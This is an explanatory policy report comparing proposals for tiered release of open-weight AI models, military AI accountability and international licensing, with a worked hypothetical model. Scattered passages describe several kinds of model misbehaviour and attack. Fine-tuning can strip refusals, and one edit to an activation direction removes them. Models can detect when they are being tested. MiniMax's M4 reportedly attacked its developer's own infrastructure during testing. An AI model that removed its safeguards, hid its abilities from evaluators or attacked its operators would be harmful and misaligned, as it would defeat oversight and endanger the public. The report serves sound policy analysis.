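# Proposals for tiered open-source rules, military accountability and international licensing of advanced AI

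## What do these proposals ask for, and why join three demands?

Governments that want to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can act when a company trains a system, when the company releases it, or when someone, including an army, uses it. Some proposals cover more than one of these stages. They would set stricter conditions for publishing more capable models, hold armed forces accountable for the AI they use, and require a licence to build or release the most capable systems, under terms agreed between states. Few documents set out all three demands in full. Most advocates develop one in detail and cover the others briefly or not at all.

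### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

The kind of model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers. Training starts with numbers that produce nonsense. A program then runs the model over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the output. The finished numbers are called the model's weights, and anyone who has them and a fairly short program to run them has the model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the successor to a 2025 review by experts from some 30 countries. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that this matters for policy because many more people can use a model than could have made one.

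Developers choose how much of a model to release. With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's computers and customers send requests to a hosted service. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own hardware. People often call these models "open source", but strictly that term also requires open code and information about the training data, which most developers who publish weights don't release. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that gap holds, most of what a closed model can do today will be available for download fairly soon, unless someone decides to restrict such releases.

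Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model for drafting, or a university might do so for a minority language that the original developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. A chatbot refuses to help with a bomb because its developer trained it to refuse, and the effect of that training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so anyone who has the weights can train it away. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training without noticing, and standard tests often missed the change.

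Suppose a developer publishes a model and, a month later, someone discovers that it gives real help with making a pathogen. If the model were closed, the company could change it for every user that afternoon, close accounts and search its logs. If the weights are open, the developer can ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to take the files down. That deters casual users, but copies remain on private drives, and a determined person can find one posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it, and products that other firms have built on the old version keep the flaw.

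Researchers are working on weights that resist tampering. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising. By one estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers add afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Neither technique lets developers recall a model after release. Closed weights can also be stolen, and a stolen model would be equally impossible to recall, though nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft as of December 2025. Because published weights can't be recalled, any check meant to control who gets an open-weight model has to come before publication.

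### Two kinds of licence

The word "licence" has two different meanings in this debate, which causes confusion. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain in *Unbundling AI Openness* that copyright law automatically gives whoever writes a program control over its copying, distribution and modification. A software licence is the owner's permission to do some of those things, with terms attached. Common open-source licences such as MIT, Apache and GPL deal mainly with copying and redistribution, and let people use the software for any purpose. Some AI developers add their own restrictions. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbade military use, but Özcan and colleagues recount that the models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work. Meta's remedy would be a lawsuit, which would do little against a foreign army.

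A government licence is permission to build, hold or release a system, and doing so without one is illegal. The campaign group ControlAI has drafted a licensing scheme for any country to adopt, in which a regulator licenses the developers of the most advanced models under a three-tiered system. A model can have either kind of licence without the other. For example, a developer might attach a very permissive software licence to a model that the state has forbidden it to publish.

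### The three demands

The proposals would replace the choice between "open" and "closed" weights with tiers. Developers could still publish weak models freely. For models that could do more harm, they would have to show stronger evidence of safety before publishing. For the most dangerous models, they might have to withhold the weights or give them only to vetted researchers. Özcan and colleagues describe this as openness in proportion to demonstrated safety.

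The proposals on military use would require governments to keep people in control of the force that AI systems help to apply, test those systems against a stated standard, and be accountable for what goes wrong. They range from internal rules for one defence ministry to a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

Developers would need a government licence for the strongest systems, and states would agree on the conditions so that a company that fails to meet them in one country cannot move to another. Trager and colleagues have worked out one design in detail, in which an international body would certify that states enforce the agreed standards, rather than certify companies. Their scheme deliberately excludes the military.

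### A package from 2024

In May 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators published a "roadmap" for AI policy that left most of the rules to committees. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works on extreme risks from technology, published *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), a long list of recommendations. The report also covers other subjects, including deepfakes, liability and research funding, but it is a useful example because it puts release rules, military rules and licensing into one set of requests to one legislature.

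It would require open-weight models to be tested before release. The government, or independent auditors it approves, would examine each model in an environment secure enough for the level of risk, if necessary in a facility of the kind agencies use for classified material. Because people can modify a model once its weights are released, testing only its intended use would be inadequate. The auditors would have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and will fine-tune the model or combine it with other tools to gain unforeseen abilities. If the protections fell short, the authorities could suspend publication until the developer fixed the problem.

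The accompanying liability rule is less carefully drafted. The Future of Life Institute would first make developers responsible for taking "all reasonable measures" against harmful retraining, and for harm that follows when they fail to. A few lines later, it would hold them liable if their model "was used to substantially enable illegal activities", with no mention of reasonable measures. Under this second version, a developer who had taken all reasonable measures could still be liable. The only safe course might be to withhold the weights, particularly since the institute itself calls removing safeguards trivial.

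On the military there are five requests:

- Nuclear launch systems would stay separate from CJADC2, a Pentagon programme to link data from all the armed services into one network.
- Every defence office that builds, buys or uses military AI would have a board of AI ethics officers.
- The Pentagon's AI office would write protocols for measuring accuracy, and Congress would bar systems below "five-digit accuracy", or 99.999%.
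- Congress would write the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons into law and raise its standard from "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control", with a report on what that means in practice.
- Money would go to defences against autonomous weapons that do not themselves rely on explosive or physical force, in preference to more offensive ones.

The nuclear request is the easiest to check, since the Pentagon would be preserving a separation that already existed. The accuracy standard, which allows one error in 100,000, is much harder to define because what counts as an error depends on the task. A program that reads licence plates has an error rate, but a system that advises a commander on a plan of attack may not have one in any agreed sense. The institute leaves the Pentagon to resolve that problem. All five requests are for controls that operate in advance.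 None provides for an inquiry, a penalty or compensation after an unlawful strike, so "accountability" in its ordinary sense is mostly missing.

Under the licensing proposal, a developer would need an independent audit and a "license for distribution" from the US government for any model that crossed any one of four thresholds: 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, 100 billion parameters (weights), 2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training data, or a set score on a test of ability or risk. The institute estimated that fewer than ten systems then in existence would cross the training computation threshold. The developer would bear the burden of proof, and a new federal authority would oversee the arrangement.

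The package contains little on agreement with other states, with no treaty, international body or common standard. Foreign countries appear as places to keep chips and models away from, or as allies whom the US should persuade that autonomous weapons are not the best response to autonomous weapons. The closest it comes to cooperation is a remark that rivals might willingly adopt chips with built-in security features if those features protected privacy. Treaties would have been a relevant subject because US treaties need the consent of the Senate, to which the institute was writing, though that audience may also explain its focus on domestic law.

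The demands do overlap in one proposal. The institute wanted Congress to pass a bill on export controls for AI systems, amended so that publishing certain model weights would count as an export. The amendment reflects the fact that publishing weights online delivers them to every country at once.

### The case for joining them

Much of the argument for a joint package rests on that last observation. If publishing a model makes it available to every country, it also makes it available to every army, so rules about release also affect weapons, even if their drafters didn't intend that.

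Chinese records give some idea of how this works. In October 2025 the Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement documents. The review described the P60, a military vehicle from the arms maker Norinco that runs on DeepSeek's model. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* quotes a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui Province seeking a cyber training range that could integrate DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". Another request sought a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. Tenders record what an army would like to have, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed, a caveat that NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* kept in its version of the story.

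DeepSeek is also a slightly awkward example, because it is a Chinese company and the Chinese army could presumably have obtained its models even if they weren't public. Llama fits the argument better because its American owner refused permission in writing and, if the allegation is right, the refusal made no difference.

The owner of a closed model can refuse military uses and enforce that refusal. When Anthropic declined to allow unlimited military use of its technology, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", according to TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*. OpenAI then had its own deal with the Pentagon. One company's refusal therefore does not keep AI from a military that has other suppliers, which is a reason to want a common rule on military use. With open weights, the developer cannot enforce even its own refusal, because a military can run the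 model without asking.

Another argument for joining the demands is that the international licence would cover only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues define this as everything except what is "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as by the military and intelligence services. If a regulator following the agreed standards refused a company permission for a training run, the defence ministry could take over the project. The chips, engineers and resulting model could all be the same, but the licence would no longer apply. Rival governments can see this, so each has reason to doubt that the other's compliance means much.

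This argument rests on incentives, and no such licence exists yet to test it. In favour of their narrower scheme, Trager and colleagues note that private industry produced the overwhelming majority of leading models in 2022, when US firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the federal government roughly $3 billion. But nobody then had a reason to move the work into a ministry, and a strict civilian licence would create one. Trager and colleagues themselves say that industry leads "at least for now".

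The last link between the demands is that models cross borders. If one country restricts its own developers, its citizens and enemies can still download whatever a laxer country allows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that misuse of open-weight models is a shared international concern, because the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly". *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) adds that technologies with military applications may need entirely new forms of governance. Robert Trager is also the lead author of the scheme that leaves out the military, so a person can evidently see the connection without joining the demands in a single proposal.

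### The case for separating them

Combining the demands gives anyone who objects to one of them a reason to reject all three. Suppose 70 of 100 senators would accept each demand on its own. A joint bill would still get 70 votes if the same 30 senators opposed every demand, but only 10 if each demand had a different 30 opponents. (Combining them would also gain some votes, since a senator who badly wants one demand may accept the others to get it.) How much support is lost depends on how much the opponents overlap, and in this case they seem not to overlap very much.

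In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, for example, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's position as its chief global affairs officer. He supports mandatory national safety rules and compatible international standards, including standards for when development should slow or stop, which goes a long way towards meeting the international demand. But he does not want safety policy for the most advanced systems to become "open-weights policy by another name", because he says most open models compete on cost, control and speed, well behind the leading edge. He also warns against rejecting good policy because it is imperfect. OpenAI has its own business to protect and publishes some open-weight models, but a legislator counting votes still has to plan for an ally that would support one part of the package and fight another. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter urging the United States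 to lead in open-weight AI, which suggests that a larger group shares OpenAI's objection. Defence ministries would have different complaints, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests how firmly they might press them.

Trager and colleagues argue that the difficulties of arms control, which is slow and often fails, "should not hold up" civilian rules, which many governments were already discussing in 2023. They want work on military AI to proceed in parallel and expect civilian rules to help it, because armies buy much of their technology from civilian supply chains and inspectors could test monitoring methods on companies before anyone tries them on a defence ministry. This is reasonable, but a project refused under civilian rules could still go ahead as a military one.

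Even the international demand can be divided by policy area. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine areas and finds strong benefits from international rules in some, including model evaluations and incident monitoring, and lower or mixed benefits in others, such as chip distribution.

Some of the demands depend on each other more than others do, and this seems to matter more than whether one favours packages in general. International licensing would have a major gap if it exempted militaries, so it and military accountability are strongly linked, at least in the long run. Release rules need foreign cooperation to the extent that foreign developers can match what domestic ones hold back. But a country can forbid its own army to connect AI to nuclear launch systems without deciding what to do about open weights, and it can test open models before release without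 first reforming its army. Combining release rules and military accountability in one bill would add opponents and bring little benefit.

The Future of Life Institute has itself backed different sets of demands. It helped to organise *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of 2026, which has 34 principles and, as Dawn reported, brought together the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups. That shows a very broad list can attract a broad coalition, though signing principles is much easier than voting for a statute. On legislation, the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, prefers a narrower start. He told TechCrunch that child safety is the most promising route to compulsory testing before release, which lawmakers could later extend to other dangers. The institute has also been publicising a separate call by government leaders for negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty.

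## How would tiered rules for open-weight models work?

A tiered rule has to divide models into classes, set a condition for release in each class, and assign someone to decide which class a new model belongs in. A single class for all open-weight models would be too broad. Özcan and colleagues found that, among the ten text-generating models downloaded most from Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities, but safety tests designed for the largest of these models would be wasted on the smallest.

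A Brussels think tank, a Chinese scholar and an American AI company have each proposed a way to divide models, or access to them, into tiers. They disagree mainly about who should decide and what would justify a refusal.

### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

*Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations paper, starts from the fact that each developer now judges its own releases. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially posing a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may not have been as dangerous. But Özcan and colleagues conclude that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

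Under the proposal, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would develop common thresholds and documented tests, because formal international standards, though better in principle, take too long to write. A developer could then argue for release with a safety case, a format the UK's AI Security Institute uses. A safety case consists of precise claims about the model, evidence for each claim, and an argument connecting the two. For example, a developer might claim that its model gives a chemistry graduate no useful help with nerve agents, report what happened when graduates tried to get such help, and explain why a more determined person would have done no better.

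Specialists in each field would help to set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological misuse. The US National Academies report concentrated on specialised biological design tools, while the RAND Corporation report mainly examined general language models. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. RAND's warning was much more urgent, though, and regulators who had read only one of the reports might reasonably choose different policies depending on which one it was.

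Most models would remain open, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones that meet a credible standard. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could still download it. This idea comes from biomedical databases such as UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American archive of genetic and health data. Only trusted users can access those databases, and they must meet security standards.

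The comparison has limits. A leak of medical records is a serious breach of privacy but does not give strangers a new ability, whereas one careless researcher who leaked a model's weights would give everyone the ability that the vetting was meant to restrict. In a shorter article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel concede that applying the database approach to AI "would require careful new design".

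Other researchers could use a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can work with the model without holding its weights. This is safer than sharing the weights, but it loses much of what people want from open weights, such as the freedom to run a model without depending on its owner. Sandboxes also cost money to build and monitor, and Özcan and colleagues expect developers who value openness to pay for them.

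The proposal acknowledges that some future models may not fit any safe tier of openness, which would leave most of the world without them. It accepts this as possibly the safest result, especially if governments, safety institutes and technical experts agree. Better methods of tracing copies, or safeguards that survive tampering, might later make such a model safe to release. The proposal does not specify who could refuse a release in the meantime. It expects the framework to develop through everything from voluntary industry efforts to binding law, but an institute that only publishes thresholds would have no power to stop a developer that ignored them.

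### Filing, review and refusal in China

Chen Bing of Nankai University would give that power to the state. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes three tiers that Chen proposed in May 2026 at a roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Basic, general-purpose technology would go through a filing process with regulators. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls, which require permission before technology goes abroad. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, although Chen would allow limited opening "within a strictly controlled scope".

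The word "strategic" makes Chen's scheme quite different from the think tank's. Under *Beyond the Binary*, a developer may publish a model after showing that it is safe. Chen's categories could also cover a model that is safe but too valuable to give to a rival country. But Cheung and Wang explain that open weights serve Chinese security too, because ministries, banks and the army can run them offline on secret data without depending on a supplier who might cut them off. An official applying Chen's tiers would have to weigh both considerations.

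Another scholar, Huang Li, has called for a negative list of models that developers may not publish. It would cover any model whose weights someone could use to work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. A major state research fund supported the project behind this proposal. Neither Huang's list nor Chen's tiers are law, and a court's hosting of a roundtable does not mean it has adopted the speakers' proposals.

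In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export bans and restrictions, with comments due by 15 November. Exporters had to register in the meantime. According to Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities with it. But open-source releases would qualify for near-automatic permits, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

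This is considerably more permissive toward open-source releases than the substantive controls Chen proposed for frontier technology. It is consistent with Webster's view in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against security.

### Widening access in stages

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines Lab, proposes widening access to a single model in stages. The company, which makes the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, would first give hosted access to a limited group, including defenders who can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The public would get monitored access later, so that the company could see how people misuse the model while it can still intervene.

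Hosted fine-tuning is a further step towards openness. Fine-tuning normally requires a copy of the weights, but with a hosted service, customers supply the data and control the training while the weights stay on the provider's computers. Customers can adapt the model much more deeply than by typing instructions, which also allows more serious misuse. The provider can still monitor them and cut off their access.

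Thinking Machines also wants vetted safety researchers to examine a model's internal workings. Researchers discovered how shallow refusals are by studying open weights, and one group removed a model's tendency to refuse by changing a single direction in its internal activity. A company that only let researchers type questions to its model might never have learned this.

These stages need not end in publication. At each one, the developer itself would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that was too dangerous last year might be acceptable once defences have improved. Thinking Machines runs a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, which gives it a commercial interest here but also practical experience of the middle stage.

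Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company tested them internally, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what people could already get from downloadable models. The company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk. That reasoning worked because comparable or stronger models were already public. It could not justify releasing a model stronger than any open one, which is the case where a tiered rule matters most.

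Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models near the leading edge. It calls the current version a high-level framework, "not a complete release standard". It has not specified what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, which changes should halt progress, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish more detail on tests, access criteria and stop conditions.

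| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | What the top tier forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Safety institutes develop thresholds; the power to refuse a release remains unsettled | Tests against specific threats, possibly presented in a safety case | Public release, and possibly even vetted downloads |
| Chen Bing | The state | A security assessment for frontier technology; importance to national security for core technology | Publication in principle, with limited exceptions under strict control |
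| Huang Li | The government, through a negative list | Whether the weights could help someone make certain weapons or find vulnerabilities | Publication of the weights |
| Thinking Machines | The developer | Tests with safeguards removed, experience from earlier stages, and the readiness of defenders | Publication until the evidence supports it, with no permanent ban |

### One model under each scheme

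Suppose a developer finishes a model called Magpie. Given one night and the source code of a popular web server, Magpie finds twelve unreported flaws and writes working attacks for three. The best open-weight rival finds two flaws and cannot exploit either. One closed model does about as well as Magpie. Magpie is unremarkable at biology and persuasion. It refuses to write attacks for strangers, but an afternoon of fine-tuning removes the refusal.

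Under *Beyond the Binary*, a safety institute would want to know what Magpie enables a real attacker to do, such as whether someone of average skill could use it to break into a hospital's network. The developer could not rely on the refusal in its safety case, because users could easily remove it. If Magpie exceeded the threshold, its value to security research would make it a good candidate for vetted downloads or a sandbox.

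However, a vetting system copied from biomedicine might choose the wrong people. It works well for a university laboratory with an ethics board and a data manager, but the person best placed to fix the web server could be its unpaid maintainer, who has no institution to vouch for them.

Under Chen's scheme, officials could plausibly classify Magpie in two ways. If they treated it as frontier technology, the developer would need a security assessment and export permission, and might then be able to publish the weights. If they decided that it bore on national security, it would normally stay closed. The second classification seems quite likely, because finding software flaws is useful to intelligence agencies as well as to criminals. Under Huang's proposal, the developer could not publish the weights, because someone could use them to find vulnerabilities.

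The October draft would restrict technology for finding vulnerabilities, but an open-source release could get a near-automatic permit. Magpie also writes working attacks, and the export ban might apply if officials classed this as generating malicious code. The outcome could therefore depend on which of Magpie's abilities an official considered more important.

Thinking Machines would probably give the web server's maintainers hosted access first. It cites as a precedent Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. The maintainers could repair the twelve flaws and use Magpie to look for more. Thinking Machines could then let some of them fine-tune the hosted model to build better defensive tools, and let the public use a monitored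 version.

The difficult decision is when to publish the weights. Suppose 200,000 organisations run the web server, and after six months 95% have installed the repairs. The other 10,000 are still vulnerable, and some of them may be hospitals. Thinking Machines has not said whether 95% would count as ready. Even after the known flaws are repaired, Magpie could still find new ones in next year's software, although developers could by then use it to check their code before release.

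Publishing a version of Magpie without its security skills might help. Thinking Machines is investigating whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. Its most promising example is biology, where some of the danger comes from particular laboratory facts that a developer can leave out of the training data. Finding flaws in code is much closer to ordinary programming, so it would probably be harder to remove that ability without making the model worse at programming.

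The Chinese company MiniMax has faced a similar choice with its new flagship model, M4. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 8 December 2026), M4 found numerous serious flaws in widely used open-source code and attacked the company's own infrastructure in testing. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the general release and said it would offer them separately to a limited set of domestic research institutions. This combines vetted access, as in *Beyond the Binary*, with a domestic-only restriction closer to Chen's "strictly controlled scope".

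### Do the schemes say where the lines fall?

Critics can fairly object that it is easy to name tiers but much harder to define the boundaries between them. How each scheme would treat Magpie depends on facts that its author does not supply. Özcan and colleagues insist on concrete, testable criteria for release, but leave safety institutes to write them. Chen's tiers, as Cheung and Wang report them, have no test for distinguishing "frontier" from "core" technology. Thinking Machines lists the criteria it still has to develop.

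Huang comes closest to setting a threshold, but it is an odd one, because many ordinary coding models can find simple vulnerabilities and a literal reading of the rule would forbid publishing their weights too. A workable version would need to specify how serious the vulnerabilities are, and how much skill and computing power the user needs. Webster similarly points out that Mythos's discoveries came from a skilled security team using a new model with Anthropic's computing resources.

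A think tank can reasonably leave some of this to people who run tests. A precise number chosen too early can measure the wrong thing. A threshold of 10^25 training operations, for example, is easy to apply, but a smaller model trained intensively on security work might fall below it and still be as dangerous as Magpie. The objection is stronger against a government that adopts the tiers without the tests, because developers could not predict what it would allow.

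In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that defines its tiers, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model that is mediocre overall but exceptional at hacking would therefore still receive scrutiny.

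A model weaker than the strongest open model is in tier L1, and DeepSeek can publish it under standard procedures. L2 covers models that match or beat the strongest open model but remain behind the leading closed models. For these, DeepSeek has to mitigate the risks, test the model without the protections of its hosted service, consider a phased release, and get approval from its ethics committee. A model that reaches the level of the leading closed models is in L3. DeepSeek will publish its weights only if an analysis documents a safety margin below critical risk levels, or "red lines", and the committee approves.

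Magpie would be in L3 for cyberattacks because it matches the best closed model in that area, even though it is unremarkable in others. None of the other schemes gives as clear an answer. Whether DeepSeek could publish Magpie would still depend on the red line and the size of the margin. The company relies on expert judgment for these rather than fixed numbers, and does not promise to publish its full analysis. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek keeps its safety evaluators in a separate part of the organisation from the staff who manage releases, but it can still release a model despite its own safety concerns.

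The boundaries between DeepSeek's tiers also shift whenever another company releases a stronger model. Suppose the strongest open model scores 40 out of 100 on a hacking test and the strongest closed model scores 80. A smaller version of Magpie that scores 55 is in L2. If a less careful competitor then publishes a model that scores 60, the smaller Magpie drops to L1 without having changed, and DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures.

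The argument for this is good, since an attacker who can already download the stronger model gains little from the weaker one. But a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a large increase in danger. In 2025, OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues objected to this kind of comparison, calling the standard a "moving target". Under such a standard, the least cautious developer in any country can weaken the requirements for everyone else.

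## How can anyone tell which tier a model belongs in?

A regulator can sort models by what went into them, usually the amount of computation used in training, or by what they can do in tests. Each measure misses things the other catches. Open-weight models are harder to classify because anyone can modify them after the regulator has tested them.

### Counting computation

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, such as the 10^25 operations in the Future of Life Institute's licensing proposal. Its advantage is that nobody has to test the model. A common estimate of the arithmetic is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. A developer can work this out before training starts, and an inspector could check the answer against the developer's chips without knowing anything about biology or hacking.

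Computation is only a rough guide to ability, though, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. If a model took 10^25 operations to train in 2024, an equally capable one would take about an eighth of that in 2027 and fall well below the threshold. The regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the rules would then cover more and more firms.

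Other measures of size can become misleading sooner. NTIA's *Recommendations*, from a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency, discuss an executive order that defined the models of concern partly by their "tens of billions of parameters". Meta's Llama 2 70B fitted that description. Its later Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did not, yet it beat the larger model on a number of benchmarks. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens and the large one on 2 trillion, so by the usual estimate they took similar amounts of computation (7.2 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^23 operations). A compute threshold would have treated them alike, which seems right. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would have made the opposite mistake to the executive order, because it also required a licence above 2 trillion training tokens. That would have covered Llama 3 8B, which runs on a good laptop.

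Specialised models are harder to sort into tiers by any measure of size. NTIA notes that some tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of parameters, and that a personal computer is enough to make a deepfake video.

Size is also a poor guide to what a developer adds later. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, made K3.1 Pro by giving its existing Kimi K3 much more training after the main run, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot found the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily with the amount of this later training. A rule based on the number of weights would put both models in the same class.

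Compute thresholds can still be useful despite these failures. NTIA would use them as a first step to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) would let regulators adjust the result once tests show that a large model is harmless or a small one dangerous. That seems the best use of thresholds, provided regulators have another way to notice the small biological tools.

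### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold assigns a model to a tier based on what it can do. De Gregorio's example is consistent success at writing working attacks on critical software flaws. Because the threshold is based on dangerous abilities, it would cover a small model with a rare and harmful skill but not a huge one that was no use to an attacker.

Testing also requires a finished model, testers who know the field and a good test. Even then, it reveals only the abilities that testers manage to draw out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites work in which a little extra training and longer reasoning took a model well beyond its advertised abilities. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that leading models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

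Tests can also overstate what a model knows. One popular test of biological knowledge has four answers to each question, so random guessing should score 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%.

Testers can examine a closed model as customers will get it, with its refusals and monitoring in place. With an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues say, testers have to estimate the most that a well-resourced person could get out of the weights after further training. Few people have those resources, but one professional team can strip out the safeguards and post the result, and then ordinary users only have to download it.

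Tse and colleagues therefore want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. Their framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights, because even maliciously modified versions would pose an acceptable risk.
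- **Yellow:** the developer restricts access or widens it in stages.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

The framework does not specify how much lower the thresholds should be. It relies on an overall judgment that weighs the model's abilities, its likely users and the conditions of its use against society's capacity to withstand the harm. Better cybersecurity or compulsory checks on DNA orders would raise that capacity, so an unchanged model could move into a lower-risk zone.

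This is sensible for one country, but published weights reach every country. A model that does little damage where hospitals have good network security could do a great deal where they don't, and the developer cannot limit publication to countries with good security.

Even a careful test covers only one version of a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how people can turn a model that passed into many modified versions that would have failed, and use them before anyone tests them. Tse and colleagues ask developers to test again after any material change to the training, the tools or the form of release. That would cover Moonshot's move from K3 to K3.1 Pro, but not an outsider who retrains the published weights, so the original tier has to allow for what outsiders might do with them.

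### Marginal risk

Suppose a criminal with the best tools already available could break into 30 of 100 test networks, and a newly published model raises that to 33. The model's marginal risk is the extra three networks. Measuring risk this way excludes help that people could easily get elsewhere. NTIA wanted the government to consider restrictions only when marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits.

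How an open-weight model compares with the best closed models can also determine how much testing it gets. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive tests and outside audits for releases that exceed the best closed models. Those that match them would get standardised tests, and those well below would get something simpler.

As with DeepSeek's tiers, small increases can add up. If a rule allows any release that adds no more than five networks, eight releases can each pass while together raising the total from 30 to 70. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold. A regulator could go further and cap the total at, say, 50 networks, however few each release adds.

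If the best public model stands at 49, a developer refused permission for a model at 52 could fairly complain that it adds only three and that rivals who added more got permission. Refusing is still reasonable, because any ceiling on a total has to stop somebody whose own contribution is small. The more serious problem is that a foreign developer could ignore the ceiling.

The result also depends on what the developer compares its model with. According to Maier, Moonshot defended publishing K3.1 Pro partly by arguing that it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But someone who wants to attack a hospital with a closed model has to get around its refusals and may lose the account. An open-weight model with the same test score is more useful to that person, so comparing scores alone understates the risk that publication adds.

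### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling and Inkling-Small shows fairly well what a marginal-risk test involves. The company ran three groups of tests itself. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, testing what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of harmful requests, including tasks in which the models used tools. The third, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio, paired harmful prompts with innocent ones that looked similar, so a model could not get a perfect score by refusing everything.

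In all of these, Thinking Machines found results in line with those of other open-weight models. The four outside testers each looked for something different:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Breaches of the company's rules for the model's behaviour |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including in conversations about suicide and eating disorders |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
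| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

The testers found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed. Where they examined safeguards, they did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing models.

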